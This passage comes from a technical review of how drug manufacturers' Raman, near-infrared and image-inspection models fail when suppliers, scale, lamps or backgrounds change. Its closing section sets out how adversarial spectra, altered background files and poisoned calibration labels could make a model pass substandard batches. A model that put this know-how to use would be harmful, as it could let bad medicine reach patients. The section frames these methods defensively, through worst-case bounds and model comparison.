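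In *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (2025), differences in cell line, feed and base medium limited how well a model from one batch worked on another, even though all the experimental runs from the drug maker CSL used bioreactors of the same size, 5 litres.

Hüpfl, Umprecht and colleagues (2026), in *Limits and benefits of unsupervised transfer learning for Raman spectroscopy-based bioprocess monitoring*, moved PLS models for a bacterial process from 50- and 150-litre tanks to production scale at 14,000 litres. An ordinary model with carefully chosen pre-processing estimated biomass well (R² = 0.98), but glucose was harder to estimate. The process normally keeps glucose near zero, so a raised level can mean that the pump is overfeeding the bacteria. For samples with raised glucose, the errors of the ordinary models exceeded 50% of the average level,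 so a soft sensor based on them could miss overfeeding.

### Wider calibration sets

The most direct remedy is to include the expected variation in the calibration samples. If a team measures blends made with both suppliers' lactose, each over the full range of drug content, PLS fitting favors coefficients for which b·d is close to zero.

Vertex built a lot of variation into the calibration set for its tablet model. According to Medendorp and colleagues, the set covered 8 lots of one drug and 11 of the other, 3 to 9 lots of each of seven excipients, four production lines and three spectrometers of the same type. The team also collected spectra before and after lamp changes and other maintenance. Even so, the company had to assess the model again whenever it approved a new supplier. Adding some of the variation also made the drug measurement worse, because each effect that the model must ignore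 leaves it less of the drug's signal to use.

In cell culture, new batches alone may not separate quantities that rise and fall together. Umprecht and colleagues therefore spiked some of their samples with purified antibody, which raised the antibody level without changing the cells' history. No measured substance then had a correlation with antibody stronger than 0.40, and the revised model's coefficients matched the antibody's own peaks. The error for the new cell line fell from 23.9% to 8.0%, partly because the second test included spiked samples, which widened the range used to calculate the percentage. The absolute error still fell by more than half, from 0.78 to 0.33 grams per litre. The team considers it impractical to spike samples with every substance, and misleading correlations with unmeasured substances would remain undetected.

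Han and colleagues added two of the 5-litre cultures to the 23 small ones in their calibration set. This improved all the estimates that had been poor at the larger scale, but a company can add such data only after running the process at that scale.

### Pre-processing that removes scatter

Pre-processing can remove a simple shift, such as a constant offset or a change in overall intensity, without new samples. In the portable near-infrared study, the difference between still and moving powder accounted for essentially all the variation in the raw spectra. After standard normal variate correction, the component that separated still from moving powder accounted for only about 12% of the variation.

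Pre-processing works less well when the disturbance resembles a chemical signal. Water, for example, has its own peaks, and a step that treated them as background could also remove part of the drug's signal. Han and colleagues found that the best pre-processing depended on the quantity they wanted to estimate. Their standard method took the slope of each spectrum and then normalised it. For some quantities, they also fitted a smooth baseline under the peaks and subtracted it. They tried normalising first as well. The table gives the errors in the 5-litre bioreactors as a percentage of the measured range.

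| Quantity | Standard steps | Steps chosen for this quantity | Normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-cell density | 6.6 | 6.6 | 22.2 |
| Share of cells alive | 15.8 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Glucose | 5.3 | 5.3 | 29.3 |
| Lactate | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Glutamine | 18.0 | 11.7 | 16.5 |
| Glutamate | 13.5 | 7.3 | 50.7 |
| Ammonia | 10.7 | 9.2 | 53.8 |
| Lactate dehydrogenase | 10.7 | 4.7 | 19.4 |

The improvements in the third column are probably too optimistic, because the team chose the steps using the five test cultures. The larger errors in the last column are still a useful warning. When the team reversed the two standard steps, the internal checks on the small vessels barely changed, but the errors at 5 litres rose sharply.

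### Calibration transfer

Calibration transfer adapts an existing model to a new instrument or process with less data than a new model would need. In the simplest version, the laboratory tests a few blends made with the new lactose, finds that the model's results are 2.4 points too high, and subtracts 2.4 from every later result. This works only while the error stays constant, and the error will vary if the grain size of the supplier's lactose varies from lot to lot.

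When an instrument is replaced, technicians can measure the same samples on the old and new devices and calculate a conversion between the two sets of spectra. This method suits stable tablets, but Schini and colleagues point out that it is practically impossible when the cell line, medium and instrument all change, because no sample can be chemically identical in both processes.

They instead used an algorithm that identifies differences between the processes' spectra unrelated to the substance of interest, filters them out of the old calibration data and fits a new PLS model. This requires spectra and laboratory results from at least one culture in the new process. With one culture, the glucose error fell from about 50% to between 6% and 9%, and with two it fell to 2% in the remaining culture. Merck KGaA sells both the Raman analyser and the software used in the study, so an independent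 trial would be valuable.

With this method, the error for glutamine was still 29% after two transfer cultures. The old calibration data went up to about 9 millimoles per litre, while the new process reached more than 20. Below 9, the estimates followed the laboratory values well from day 3 onwards. The algorithm could correct for a different background, but not for the lack of data at concentrations the old process had never reached.

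Hüpfl and colleagues tested methods that need spectra from the new process but no laboratory results from it. One, correlation alignment, adjusts the old spectra so that intensities at different wavelengths vary together as they do in the new spectra. Another, joint distribution optimal transport, matches old and new samples using both their spectra and their predicted concentrations. The team prepared glucose solutions in four culture media and water, trained models on one liquid and tested them on the others. Both methods kept the error below 5% of the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values). A conventional model with optimised pre-processing sometimes did worse than guessing the average.

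In the 14,000-litre tanks, the two methods cut the error for raised glucose from over 50% to about 16% and 17%. They did not help with biomass, for which the conventional model was already best. According to the paper, such methods help most when the process change has a large effect on the spectra compared with that of the substance being measured. The optimal transport method also lost accuracy when the new medium had a different range of glucose concentrations, much as Merck KGaA's method did with glutamine.

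### Weighing instead of measuring light

A company can sometimes avoid the problem by not using a spectrum. Vertex had installed its near-infrared test mainly to catch blends with too much drug-free powder, which occurred when some of the granules containing both drugs stayed in the dryer. The company replaced the test with a scale that weighs each portion of granules and a feeder that adds the drug-free powder in proportion. If the composition of the granules is known, the two weights determine the drug content of the blend.

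Medendorp and colleagues compared the two methods over ten batches. Both gave average drug contents within 2% of the target and of each other. The feeder may add as much as 13% too much or too little drug-free powder, but this changes the drug content by only about 2.5%, because that powder makes up less than a fifth of the blend. A new lactose supplier no longer causes a false reading, since grain size doesn't affect weight.

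Weighing does not measure what the powder contains, however. The calculation assumes that the granules are evenly mixed, which Vertex had to show with laboratory tests and a near-infrared probe in the blender. Moisture also adds weight. In the worst combination the team calculated, with damp granules and too much drug-free powder, one drug fell to 94.7% of the labelled amount. Weighing would also miss a mislabelled ingredient, which a spectroscopic test might detect. It is suited to detecting incorrect proportions and could not measure glucose in a bioreactor.

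### When deep networks do better than partial least squares

Deep networks can represent curved relationships that PLS cannot, but shifts in the spectrum also cause errors in their predictions. A shift d changes a network's prediction f(x) by f(x + d) − f(x), which is roughly ∇f(x)·d when d is small. The gradient ∇f(x) plays the role of b, but it differs from one spectrum to the next. The new lactose may therefore have little effect on the prediction for one blend and cause a large error for another. A network can also learn the same lactate shortcut as PLS if the training data contain it.

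Newer models often beat PLS when conditions stay the same. *RamanBench* (Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 models on 77 public Raman datasets, and PLS ranked 17th. The top models were tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. However, the benchmark trained models on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the other 20%, so it did not test whether a model trained on one dataset works on another. It includes measurements of the same substances on eight instruments, but a model that scores well on each instrument separately may still fail when a factory replaces one instrument with another.

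In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Raman Spectroscopy Across Open-Source Datasets*, Sineesh and Kamsali (2026) tested models under changed conditions. They trained five deep networks and two conventional models to identify minerals, mostly from pure samples, then tested them on rock slabs, some of them half covered in dust. On clean gabbro, a dark igneous rock, the best network was right 98% of the time and the best conventional model 85%. With dust, these figures fell to 49% and 42%. On dusty granite, the best network kept a large lead, at 85% against 67%. The networks were therefore usually more robust, but still too inaccurate on dusty gabbro to be usable.

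This is weak evidence about drug factories. The conventional models did not include PLS, and the researchers left out the pre-processing that normally helps such models. Their pharmaceutical dataset contained spectra of 32 pure compounds, and conditions did not change between training and testing. *Learning From Limited Data* is closer to factory use, and it suggests that when data are scarce, a more complex model can transfer less well between cell-culture batches than a simpler one.

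The case for a deep network is strongest when a company can train it on many batches that cover the changes expected in use. Schini and colleagues cite a network trained on 159 cultures of various cell lines that gave good results on a new line, although they could not tell whether the medium and instrument were also new. When the training data come from only eight cultures of one cell line, as in Merck KGaA's original process, there is little reason to expect a network to handle a new medium better than PLS.

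## How image-inspection models fail

New materials and ageing lamps cause errors in image-inspection models as well as spectroscopic ones, but the errors take a different form. An inspection model accepts or rejects each vial or tablet, so it can fail by accepting a defective unit or rejecting a good one. Its sensitivity is the share of defective units it rejects, and its specificity is the share of good units it accepts.

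### From the vial to the reject gate

On a typical line for injectable medicines, an inspection machine spins each vial and stops it abruptly. The liquid keeps turning and carries loose particles with it, while scratches on the glass stay still. A camera takes a rapid series of pictures, and the software looks for anything that moved between them. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine that spins each vial for 2.5 seconds and takes 40 pictures.

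Lighting determines which defects are visible. Light from below makes a glass splinter shine against a dark background, while a lamp behind the vial shows a piece of stopper as a shadow. In a cloudy product, the liquid hides particles most of the time, so *The Automated Inspection of Opaque Liquid Vaccines* (2020) used longer image sequences. Tablets don't need spinning, but the cameras have to capture both faces and the edge.

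The model turns the pictures into a score, and the machine rejects the unit if the score passes a threshold. *High Precision Medicine Bottles Vision Online Inspection System and Classification* (2021) describes a bottle line where a jet of air then blows the defective bottle off the line. The machine has to keep count of the units between the camera and the jet. If the count is off by one, the jet removes a good bottle and the defective one stays on the line, even though the model was right.

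Processing speed also limits what the model can do. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) reports that a recent defect detector took 40 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. At that rate, 40 pictures of a vial would take 1.6 seconds, but a line that fills 300 vials a minute passes one every 0.2 seconds. A factory can buy more hardware, take fewer pictures or shrink them, but shrinking can make small particles undetectable. If a picture of a 50 mm vial is 224 pixels high, a common input size, a 0.1 mm particle is less than half a pixel wide.

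### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

Older inspection software applies rules that an engineer sets by hand, such as "reject if more than 20 pixels are brighter than 50". *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Tablets* (Mahmood, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems work well under the lighting and geometry engineers configured them for, but adapt poorly to other shapes, colours and backgrounds. But an engineer can read the rule and work out when it will fail.

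A classifier learns from images that people have labelled as good or defective. It can handle much more variation than a rule if its training images include that variation. But it must assign every image to one of the classes it was trained on. If the only defects in its training images were cracks and chips, it may give a low defect score to a vial with a missing stopper and accept it.

An anomaly detector trains only on good units and rejects whatever looks different. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, give the practical reasons for this: a manufacturer can hardly foresee every defect before production starts, and pictures of good units are easier to collect. One common design cuts each good image into small patches, uses a general-purpose network to convert every patch into a list of numbers, and stores a selection of these lists in a memory M.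 For a new image, a simple anomaly score is

s = maxₚ minₘ ‖f(p) − m‖

where f(p) is the list for patch p and m runs over the lists in M. In other words, the program finds the closest stored match for each patch, and the worst-matching patch sets the score. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, set the threshold without any defective units. They run the detector on good images that they kept out of the memory, find the distance below which 95% of the values fall, and multiply it by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5.

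The weaknesses of this design are fairly easy to predict from the formula. A harmless novelty, such as a new shade of stopper, is far from everything in the memory, so the machine rejects good vials. A defect made up of ordinary-looking patches gets a low score. This is probably why Roming and colleagues' detector often failed to detect missing parts, including the contents of an empty vial. Clear glass looks normal even where there should be liquid behind it.

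### Rare defects and wrong labels

The most dangerous defects can be among the rarest. *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* (Mahler, Folzer and colleagues, 2025) classes a cracked vial or a missing stopper as critical because microbes could get in. Its worked example gives both the lowest score for frequency, illustrated as one affected batch in 180. At that assumed rate, a plant that fills one batch a day would have an affected batch about once every six months. The variety of defects is also a problem. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most recent research datasets contain four or five types of defect, while a real line may have more than 20.

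A classifier trained on few examples can memorise them instead of learning what a crack looks like in general. *The Automated Inspection of Opaque Liquid Vaccines* cites a study of freeze-dried products in which a network found faults with 85 to 90% accuracy but overfitted in this way. The developers reduced the problem by starting from a network already trained on other images. Adding handmade defective units can also help if they look enough like real ones.

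Wrong labels do more damage when defects are rare. Suppose a team has 10,000 images labelled good and 100 labelled defective. If 1% of the "good" images show a defect, half of all the defective images are labelled good, and the classifier is trained to accept them. Mislabelled images can also weaken an anomaly detector that compares new images with stored examples of good units. If one of those examples shows a cracked vial, later cracks can match it closely and be missed.

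Experts also disagree about what counts as a defect and how serious it is. Mahler and colleagues cite a survey of 13 manufacturers in which 38% classed all visible particles as critical, 38% classed them all as major, and 23% split them between the two. All of these companies would reject the vials, so the disagreement matters mainly for models that grade severity. The line between a minor defect and a cosmetic imperfection more directly affects which vials are rejected, because companies may leave vials with cosmetic imperfections in the batch. In *Automated tomographic assessment of structural defects of freeze-dried pharmaceuticals* (2024), Müller, Sack and colleagues had two independent experts grade 720 vials and used their judgements as the correct answers in the training data. Using a second expert can expose doubtful labels but can't correct a mistake that both experts make.

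### Bubbles, glass and stoppers

Spinning a vial can create air bubbles, which move with the liquid and bend light, so software that searches for movement can mistake them for particles. When Jambon and colleagues inspected a batch of 300 vials, the defects their machine reported were concentrated at the meniscus, the curved surface of the liquid, where bubbles collect. A longer image sequence can help because bubbles rise and glass sinks. Gentler spinning makes fewer bubbles but may leave heavy particles lying on the bottom. A company can also train a classifier to ignore bubbles, but it may then miss a round glass bead.

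New glass causes problems for inspection models because its seams and reflections differ and its thickness is slightly different. The hospital machine used pictures of empty vials to exclude marks on the glass from its analysis. These pictures would be out of date if the vials came from another supplier. An anomaly detector would probably reject many of the new vials, which staff would notice within minutes. A classifier is less predictable, since it might mistake a mould seam for a crack or a crack for a seam.

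An anomaly detector can be very specific to the products it was trained on. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained a detector on one collection of industrial parts and applied it unchanged to another. It ranked a random defective image above a random good one 51% of the time, about the same as chance. After they retrained about 5% of its parameters on good images of the new parts, the figure rose to 94%. New glass is a much smaller change than new parts, but the remedy is similar and takes fairly little retraining.

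### Lamps and cameras

An ageing lamp can make a machine pass defective vials or reject good ones. Suppose a rule detects bright particles on a dark background and ignores anything below 50 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A particle that reads 60 under a new lamp will read 48 when the lamp has lost a fifth of its light, so the vial passes, and the fault can go unnoticed for weeks. At another station, a rule detects shadows in front of a bright lamp and rejects anything below 150. After the same loss of light, clear liquid that used to read 180 reads 144, so the machine rejects every vial and the line stops.

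Trained models don't have such simple limits, but the same changes affect them. Heckler-Kram and colleagues list ageing lamps, stray light, and changes in camera angle or focus as causes of false rejections. A shifted camera may cut off the bottom of the vial, where heavy particles settle. Loss of focus mainly hides small defects. If blur spreads a particle's light from four pixels to 36, the particle's contrast falls to about a ninth.

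*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, 2025) reports that when drift was added to three industrial datasets, each of the eight anomaly detectors tested lost more than 60% of its average score on one measure of image-level performance.

### Learning the tray instead of the defect

A classifier uses whatever separates the two classes in its training data. If technicians photograph good tablets on the line and hand-made defective ones on a grey laboratory tray, the easiest rule to learn is "grey means defective". The model will score very well on test images taken the same way. On the line, where there is no grey tray, it may accept almost every tablet, including defective ones. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the classification, can sometimes reveal that a model is relying on the background.

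Anomaly detectors also depend on the background. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in a standard set of industrial images with random textures. The products and their defects stayed the same, but the detectors' scores fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. A factory can avoid much of this by keeping the background constant, but then has to treat a new tray or conveyor belt as a change to the model's inputs.

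### The PharmaVision tablet benchmark

Mahmood and colleagues published the PharmaVision dataset in October 2026 to test tablet classifiers on varied images. It contains 640 pictures of at most 550 tablets, which the team sorted by appearance into 91 product groups. Pharmacists took the pictures with two models of Samsung phone from about 30 cm away, without a fixed mount. They used dark, wooden and coloured backgrounds under the usual lighting at each location, then cropped each picture around the tablet.

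Half of the images show defects: 111 show chips, 75 surface abrasion, 59 cracks, 27 stains or discoloration, 25 broken tablets, 3 separating layers and 20 several defects. Only 92 of these 320 show defects that arose in production. Pharmacists made the others by damaging good tablets. A second pharmacist labelled every image without knowing the first label. The team removed borderline cases, so the scores apply only to fairly clear defects.

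The team trained twelve networks on 380 images, plus altered copies of them, and used 60 more images to choose versions of the networks and set the rejection threshold. The test set had 100 good and 100 defective tablets. This split was better than a random one because no tablet appeared in more than one part of the data and the team photographed the parts in separate sessions about two weeks apart. The lighting could therefore differ between training and testing, but nobody varied it in a controlled way. Some products appeared in both the training and test sets.

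The team tested the same networks on a new product using pillQC, a public set of images of one type of round, pink tablet under fixed lighting. They used 43 chipped and 149 good tablets and did not retrain the models or adjust the threshold. The table gives results for five of the networks, with specificities calculated from the published accuracy and sensitivity.

| Network | Sensitivity, PharmaVision | Specificity, PharmaVision | Sensitivity, pillQC | Specificity, pillQC |
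|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 89% | 88% | 63% | 99% |
| Xception | 91% | 82% | 60% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet | 76% | 93% | 74% | 94% |
| Swin-B | 81% | 92% | 30% | 95% |
| ViT-B/32 | 81% | 83% | 65% | 51% |

EfficientNetV2-S had the highest accuracy on PharmaVision, at 88.5%, but its lead over Xception and Swin-B could be due to chance. None of these models is close to ready for factory use. A factory using a model with 88% specificity would have to discard or reinspect about 240,000 good tablets from a batch of 2 million.

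On pillQC, most of the networks accepted more good tablets but missed more chips. In a factory, this could look like an improvement, because the reject rate would fall. One possible reason, which the team did not test, is that the networks may have learned to associate a round shape with good tablets. About 68% of the round tablets in the training set were good, while 63% of the capsule-shaped ones were defective, and every pillQC tablet is round.

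The test included only 43 chipped tablets, so the 95% confidence interval for EfficientNetV2-S's 63% sensitivity is 48 to 76%. The product, camera and lighting all changed together, so the test can't show which of them caused the drop in performance. The network rejected only two good pillQC tablets, so a lower threshold might have caught more chips without rejecting too many good tablets.

### A hospital comparison with human inspectors

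Jambon and colleagues compared human and automated inspection of vials at a hospital pharmacy in Lyon. They used eight 50 ml and eight 10 ml vials of water. Five of each size contained glass, stopper fragments or textile fibres, and three were clean. Three technicians inspected every vial once by hand and once on a semi-automated device that spins and magnifies the vial. An automated machine inspected each vial 30 times.

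The technicians made no mistakes, either by hand or on the semi-automated device. The machine missed defects in 23% of its inspections of defective 50 ml vials and 95% of its inspections of defective 10 ml vials. It also rejected clean vials in 22% of inspections for the 50 ml size and 42% for the 10 ml size. Across both sizes, it detected about 41% of the defects. The abstract gives 28%, but this matches the results for fibres alone, which bend light only slightly and are hard to see. The machine was also slower, taking 8 minutes for 24 vials, compared with 5 minutes by hand and 3 on the semi-automated device.

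These figures are weak evidence that people inspect better than machines. The test included only ten defective vials, and repeating an inspection 30 times provides little evidence about performance on other vials. The machine found the glass and stopper fragments every time in the 50 ml vials but missed them every time in the 10 ml vials, which suggests a problem with the set-up for small vials. The technicians had also trained on the collection that the test vials came from, so they may have recognised some.

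The comparison is even weaker evidence about trained models, because the machine looked for moving objects by comparing images, and the paper does not describe any learning from examples. The comparison does show that spinning can ruin an inspection before any model is involved. The team suspects that the machine sometimes failed to stir up the particles, which a technician would have noticed.

### Anomaly detectors under changed lighting

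For years, researchers compared anomaly detectors on MVTec AD, a set of images of 15 kinds of object and surface, including pills and capsules. The best detectors now score almost perfectly on it. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a harder set of more than 8,000 images of eight products, including a vial of liquid. Vials are difficult because the liquid bends light and creates false patterns (*SuperAD*, 2025).

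Developers train their detectors on images of good units under one kind of lighting. The hidden test set has two versions of the same scenes. One uses the training lighting, and the other mixes familiar lighting with new conditions, such as underexposure, overexposure or extra lamps. MVTec, the machine-vision software company that created the dataset, keeps the correct answers on its own server.

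The main score, F₁, measures how well a detector marks defective pixels. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of marked pixels that are defective and R is the share of defective pixels that the detector marks. The table compares two older detectors with the two best entries in a 2025 competition and with SuperADD from 2026. Each cell gives F₁ as a percentage, first under the training lighting and then under mixed lighting.

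| Detector | All eight products | Vials |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 / 3.4 | 2.3 / 2.2 |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 / 8.0 | 30.5 / 26.5 |
| RoBiS (2025) | 51.0 / 46.5 | 48.7 / 48.8 |
| ISVL (2025) | 53.8 / 51.4 | 44.0 / 42.1 |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4 / 54.4 | 64.4 / 63.5 |

New lighting used to cut some detectors' scores by half or more. The score of MSFlow, an older detector, fell from 21.8 to 9.0. Newer methods lose much less, partly because they use larger networks trained in advance on huge image collections and because their developers vary the training images. SuperADD, for example, multiplies the brightness of training images by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.

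A detector could mark only half of a crack and still reject the vial, so an F₁ of 64% does not mean that it misses 36% of defective vials. Liang and Osorio Rivera also evaluated detectors on whole images, using the chance that a detector gives a random defective image a higher score than a random good one. For INP-Former, the detector on which several of the 2025 entries were based, this chance was 99.7% on the old dataset and 63.4% on the new one.

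Lighting explains little of that fall, because the figure was only 68.2% for pictures taken under the training lighting. The new products and their defects are harder to inspect. INP-Former's developers had chosen its standard settings using the older datasets, and changing one of them raised the result for vials from 77.4% to 91.7%. A factory therefore can't assume that settings from a published benchmark will suit its own product.

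### Results from drug factories

No drug maker appears to have published the sensitivity and specificity of a trained inspection model on a running commercial line. Mahmood and colleagues cite several studies that used images from industrial tablet inspection or coating, but those studies' researchers did not release them, so nobody else can check the reported accuracy. The main public evidence on lighting changes comes from MVTec, which sells inspection software, although outside teams developed most of the detectors tested.

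Trials on real products can also overstate performance. *Intelligent Foreign Particle Inspection Machine for Injection Liquid Examination* (2009) reports that a machine correctly detected about 99.1% of 112 bottles of glucose solution with typical foreign particles. Skilled workers had selected these bottles, so the test included only particles that people could already find.

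## Deliberate manipulation of inputs and training data

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Because the attacker chooses how the input changes, a small alteration can cause a larger error than a bigger unintended change, such as one caused by a new lactose or an ageing lamp. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data instead, so that the resulting model misbehaves.

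### Who might want a wrong answer

People who work at the plant have the clearest motive to manipulate a model's inputs or training data. A rejected batch can cost a company a lot of money, so an insider may want a bad one to pass. Production and laboratory staff often have the access they need, because they prepare the samples, run the instruments and handle the files. Drug manufacturing has a long record of data fraud by insiders, though not with AI models. In 2005 Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, recalled all its products after it emerged that chemists had altered laboratory results so that failing batches passed. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to FDA.

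A dishonest supplier that sells a cheap material as the real one can manipulate a model's inputs without access to the plant's computers, because it controls what the sensor measures. In 2007 and 2008, patients received heparin, a blood thinner, in which a cheaper, chemically modified substance had replaced part of the drug. The standard tests of the time could not distinguish the substance from heparin, and FDA linked the contaminated product to deaths. Those tests did not use AI, but a spectroscopic model that checks raw materials would have the same weakness if an adulterant matched the features it relies on.

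An outside attacker might want a ransom, or to damage a company or a country's drug supply. To change a model's answers quietly, the attacker would have to get past the plant's network protection, find the right data and learn enough about the process to make a plausible change. Outsiders have disrupted drug production before, as when the NotPetya malware hit Merck & Co. in 2017, but NotPetya visibly disabled computers. There is no publicly known case of an outsider secretly altering measurements so that a plant releases bad medicine, or of anyone specifically targeting an AI model in a drug factory.

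### How far a small change can move a linear model

As with the new lactose, a shift d in the pre-processed spectrum changes a linear model's prediction by b·d = b₁d₁ + … + bₙdₙ. Suppose an attacker can change each wavelength by at most e. The largest increase comes from raising every wavelength with a positive coefficient by e and lowering every wavelength with a negative coefficient by e. No effect then cancels another, and the prediction rises by

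e × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ|).

No other change within the limit can shift the prediction more, because each term bᵢdᵢ is at most e|bᵢ|. With 500 wavelengths and a mean absolute coefficient of 2, the absolute coefficients sum to 1,000. If e is 0.001, the prediction can therefore shift by at most 1 percentage point. A blend with 94.2% of its target drug content could then be predicted to have 95.2% and pass a lower limit of 95%.

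Random noise of the same size affects the prediction far less. If every coefficient is 2 or −2 and each wavelength moves up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the prediction is 0.001 × 2 × √500 ≈ 0.045 points. The deliberate change moves the prediction about 22 times as far. A team can therefore add random noise to its spectra and see almost no effect, even though a deliberate change could push the model's prediction over a limit.

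If the model predicts 96% or more, the bound means that no change within the limit can have raised the prediction from below 95%, so the plant could send only the blends between 95% and 96% to the laboratory. This margin covers only tampering, and the model's ordinary error is additional. The limit e applies to the spectrum after pre-processing, which can enlarge a change in the raw spectrum. Standard normal variate pre-processing divides by the spectrum's standard deviation, so if that is 0.1, a change of 0.0001 in the raw spectrum can grow to about 0.001.

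### Comparing models by their worst case

Since the bound depends only on the coefficients, a team can use it to compare models before any attack occurs. Suppose model A has a typical error of 0.5 points and absolute coefficients that sum to 1,000, while model B has a typical error of 0.6 points and absolute coefficients that sum to 300. With e at 0.001, tampering could add up to 1 point to A's error but only 0.3 to B's. B is slightly less accurate without tampering, but it is probably the better choice where a wrong answer is dangerous. In PLS models, each extra latent variable usually makes the coefficients larger, which is another reason to use fewer of them.

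The comparison is fair only if both models use the same wavelengths and pre-processing. It also does not measure accuracy, since a useless model that always predicted 100% would have a sum of zero.

Deep networks have no such simple formula, because the effect of each wavelength differs from one spectrum to the next, so researchers usually search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) did this for two networks that detect cyberattacks on a simulated chemical plant. One needed a change of 60% of the original sample and the other 111%, so the second was more robust. But a search can miss a smaller change that also works, so its result is not a guarantee like the linear bound, which no attack can exceed. The paper also points out that a large enough change can turn a harmful reading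 into a truly normal one, which the model is right to accept.

### Altered spectra of a real drug

We found no attack study on a model in use at a drug factory. The closest evidence is a laboratory experiment at Purdue University, reported in *Defense against adversarial spectroscopic attacks* (Smith, Liu and Simpson, 2019). The team measured two crystal forms of clopidogrel bisulfate, a drug that prevents blood clots. Crystal form can affect how fast a drug dissolves. The team built a linear model from 252 Raman spectra, 84 for each crystal form and 84 of the background, with 1,340 channels per spectrum.

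Changing a spectrum of the first form by about 12% of its original signal, spread over the whole spectrum, moved it to the middle of the group for the second form. About 60% of that change was enough for the model to assign the wrong form with a probability above 95%. The altered spectrum still looked much like the original, but the team judged this only by eye, and a statistical check on inputs might well flag a change as large as 12%.

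Before analysing a spectrum, the software subtracts a stored background. Smith and colleagues warn that an attacker could alter the background file, which would distort every later result while leaving the raw measurements intact. Locking the model file does not prevent this if the background file can still be edited.

*Vibrational Spectroscopy Can Be Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Osadchy and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of models for Raman and infrared spectra, including some that estimate a quantity rather than assign a class. All the models were vulnerable, both conventional models and deep networks. The attacks made changes that resemble real peaks. These changes blended into the spectra much better than those from attack methods developed for images and sound, so visual inspection by an operator is a poor safeguard.

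### Attacks on simulated plants and machinery

Research on process models relies heavily on the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 simulation of a chemical plant. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) used it to test three neural networks that diagnose faults from 52 sensor values. The data covered 28 types of fault, with 100 simulated runs of each. Without an attack, the networks were right 89% to 91% of the time.

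The team then altered the sensor values by at most 3% of their standard deviation. Random changes of this size left accuracy at 75% to 88%, depending on the network, while deliberate changes cut it to between 46% and 54%. One attacker had only a record of the network's inputs and outputs and knew nothing about its design. This attack left accuracy at 52% to 54%, so it worked almost as well as those with full knowledge. Keeping a model's parameters secret is therefore weak protection if contractors or other staff can copy its data logs.

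An attacker may not need to tamper with many sensors. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* reports that altering a single variable could cause wrong classifications on both the Tennessee Eastman data and steel-plate data. *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (2025) cites two studies of attacks on deep-learning soft sensors and defences against them.

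When a model or sensor controls equipment, a false value changes the product as well as the record. *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems* (Ye and Tang, 2025) simulated attacks on two reactors in series, each with one sensor for concentration and one for temperature. The simulated attacker tried to disturb the process as much as possible without setting off an alarm. Larger disturbances were easier to detect. For the same risk of detection, false readings from the first reactor disturbed the process more than false readings from the second, probably because the first reactor feeds the second and an error there affects both. Access to more sensors also helped the attacker.

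The study assumed that the attacker knew the whole process model, and it approximated the chemistry as linear around normal operation. Its results are still a sensible guide to where a plant should start adding redundant sensors. By the same logic, the feeders and dryer on a continuous tablet line may need more protection than the equipment after them.

Drug makers also use models to predict when machines need maintenance. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, trained six networks to recognise normal running and nine kinds of bearing fault from vibration signals. All six were more than 99% accurate. When the aim was any wrong answer, the stronger of two attacks succeeded 92% to almost 100% of the time on average. Attempts to cause one particular wrong answer had average success rates of 0% for one network, 96.5% for another and 31% or below for the other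 four. Making a faulty bearing look normal was harder than making one fault look like another.

This is somewhat reassuring for maintenance models, since the most dangerous mistake is also one of the hardest to cause. It is less reassuring for vial inspection, where the model can only accept or reject, so any error on a cracked vial means accepting it.

### Poisoned and mislabelled training data

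Pozdnyakov and colleagues focused on altered inputs partly because these do not require an insider, while data poisoning often does. But insiders are the best-documented threat in drug manufacturing, which is a reason to take poisoning seriously there.

Deliberate falsification of calibration data can produce exactly the same values as an honest mistake. Suppose an analyst prepares 100 calibration blends with a badly set balance and records each drug content 1 percentage point too high. A PLS model fitted to these values will also read 1 percentage point too high on every blend. If the same analyst prepared the test samples with the same balance, their recorded values will be too high by the same amount, so the model's predictions will match them and the test will not reveal the error.

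Someone could also tamper with only some of the samples. Suppose the recorded drug content is 3 percentage points too high for calibration blends that contain the second supplier's lactose and correct for all the others. If pre-processing leaves some trace of the coarser grains in the spectrum, the model can learn to add about 3 points to its predictions for such blends. Suppose also that the test data are correct, that 2 of every 100 test blends contain this lactose, and that the model's typical error on the rest is 0.5 points. The overall error rises only to √(0.5² + 0.02 × 3²) ≈ 0.66 points, which would pass a limit of 1 point. Yet whenever the plant uses the second supplier's lactose, the model reports about 96% for a blend at 93%.

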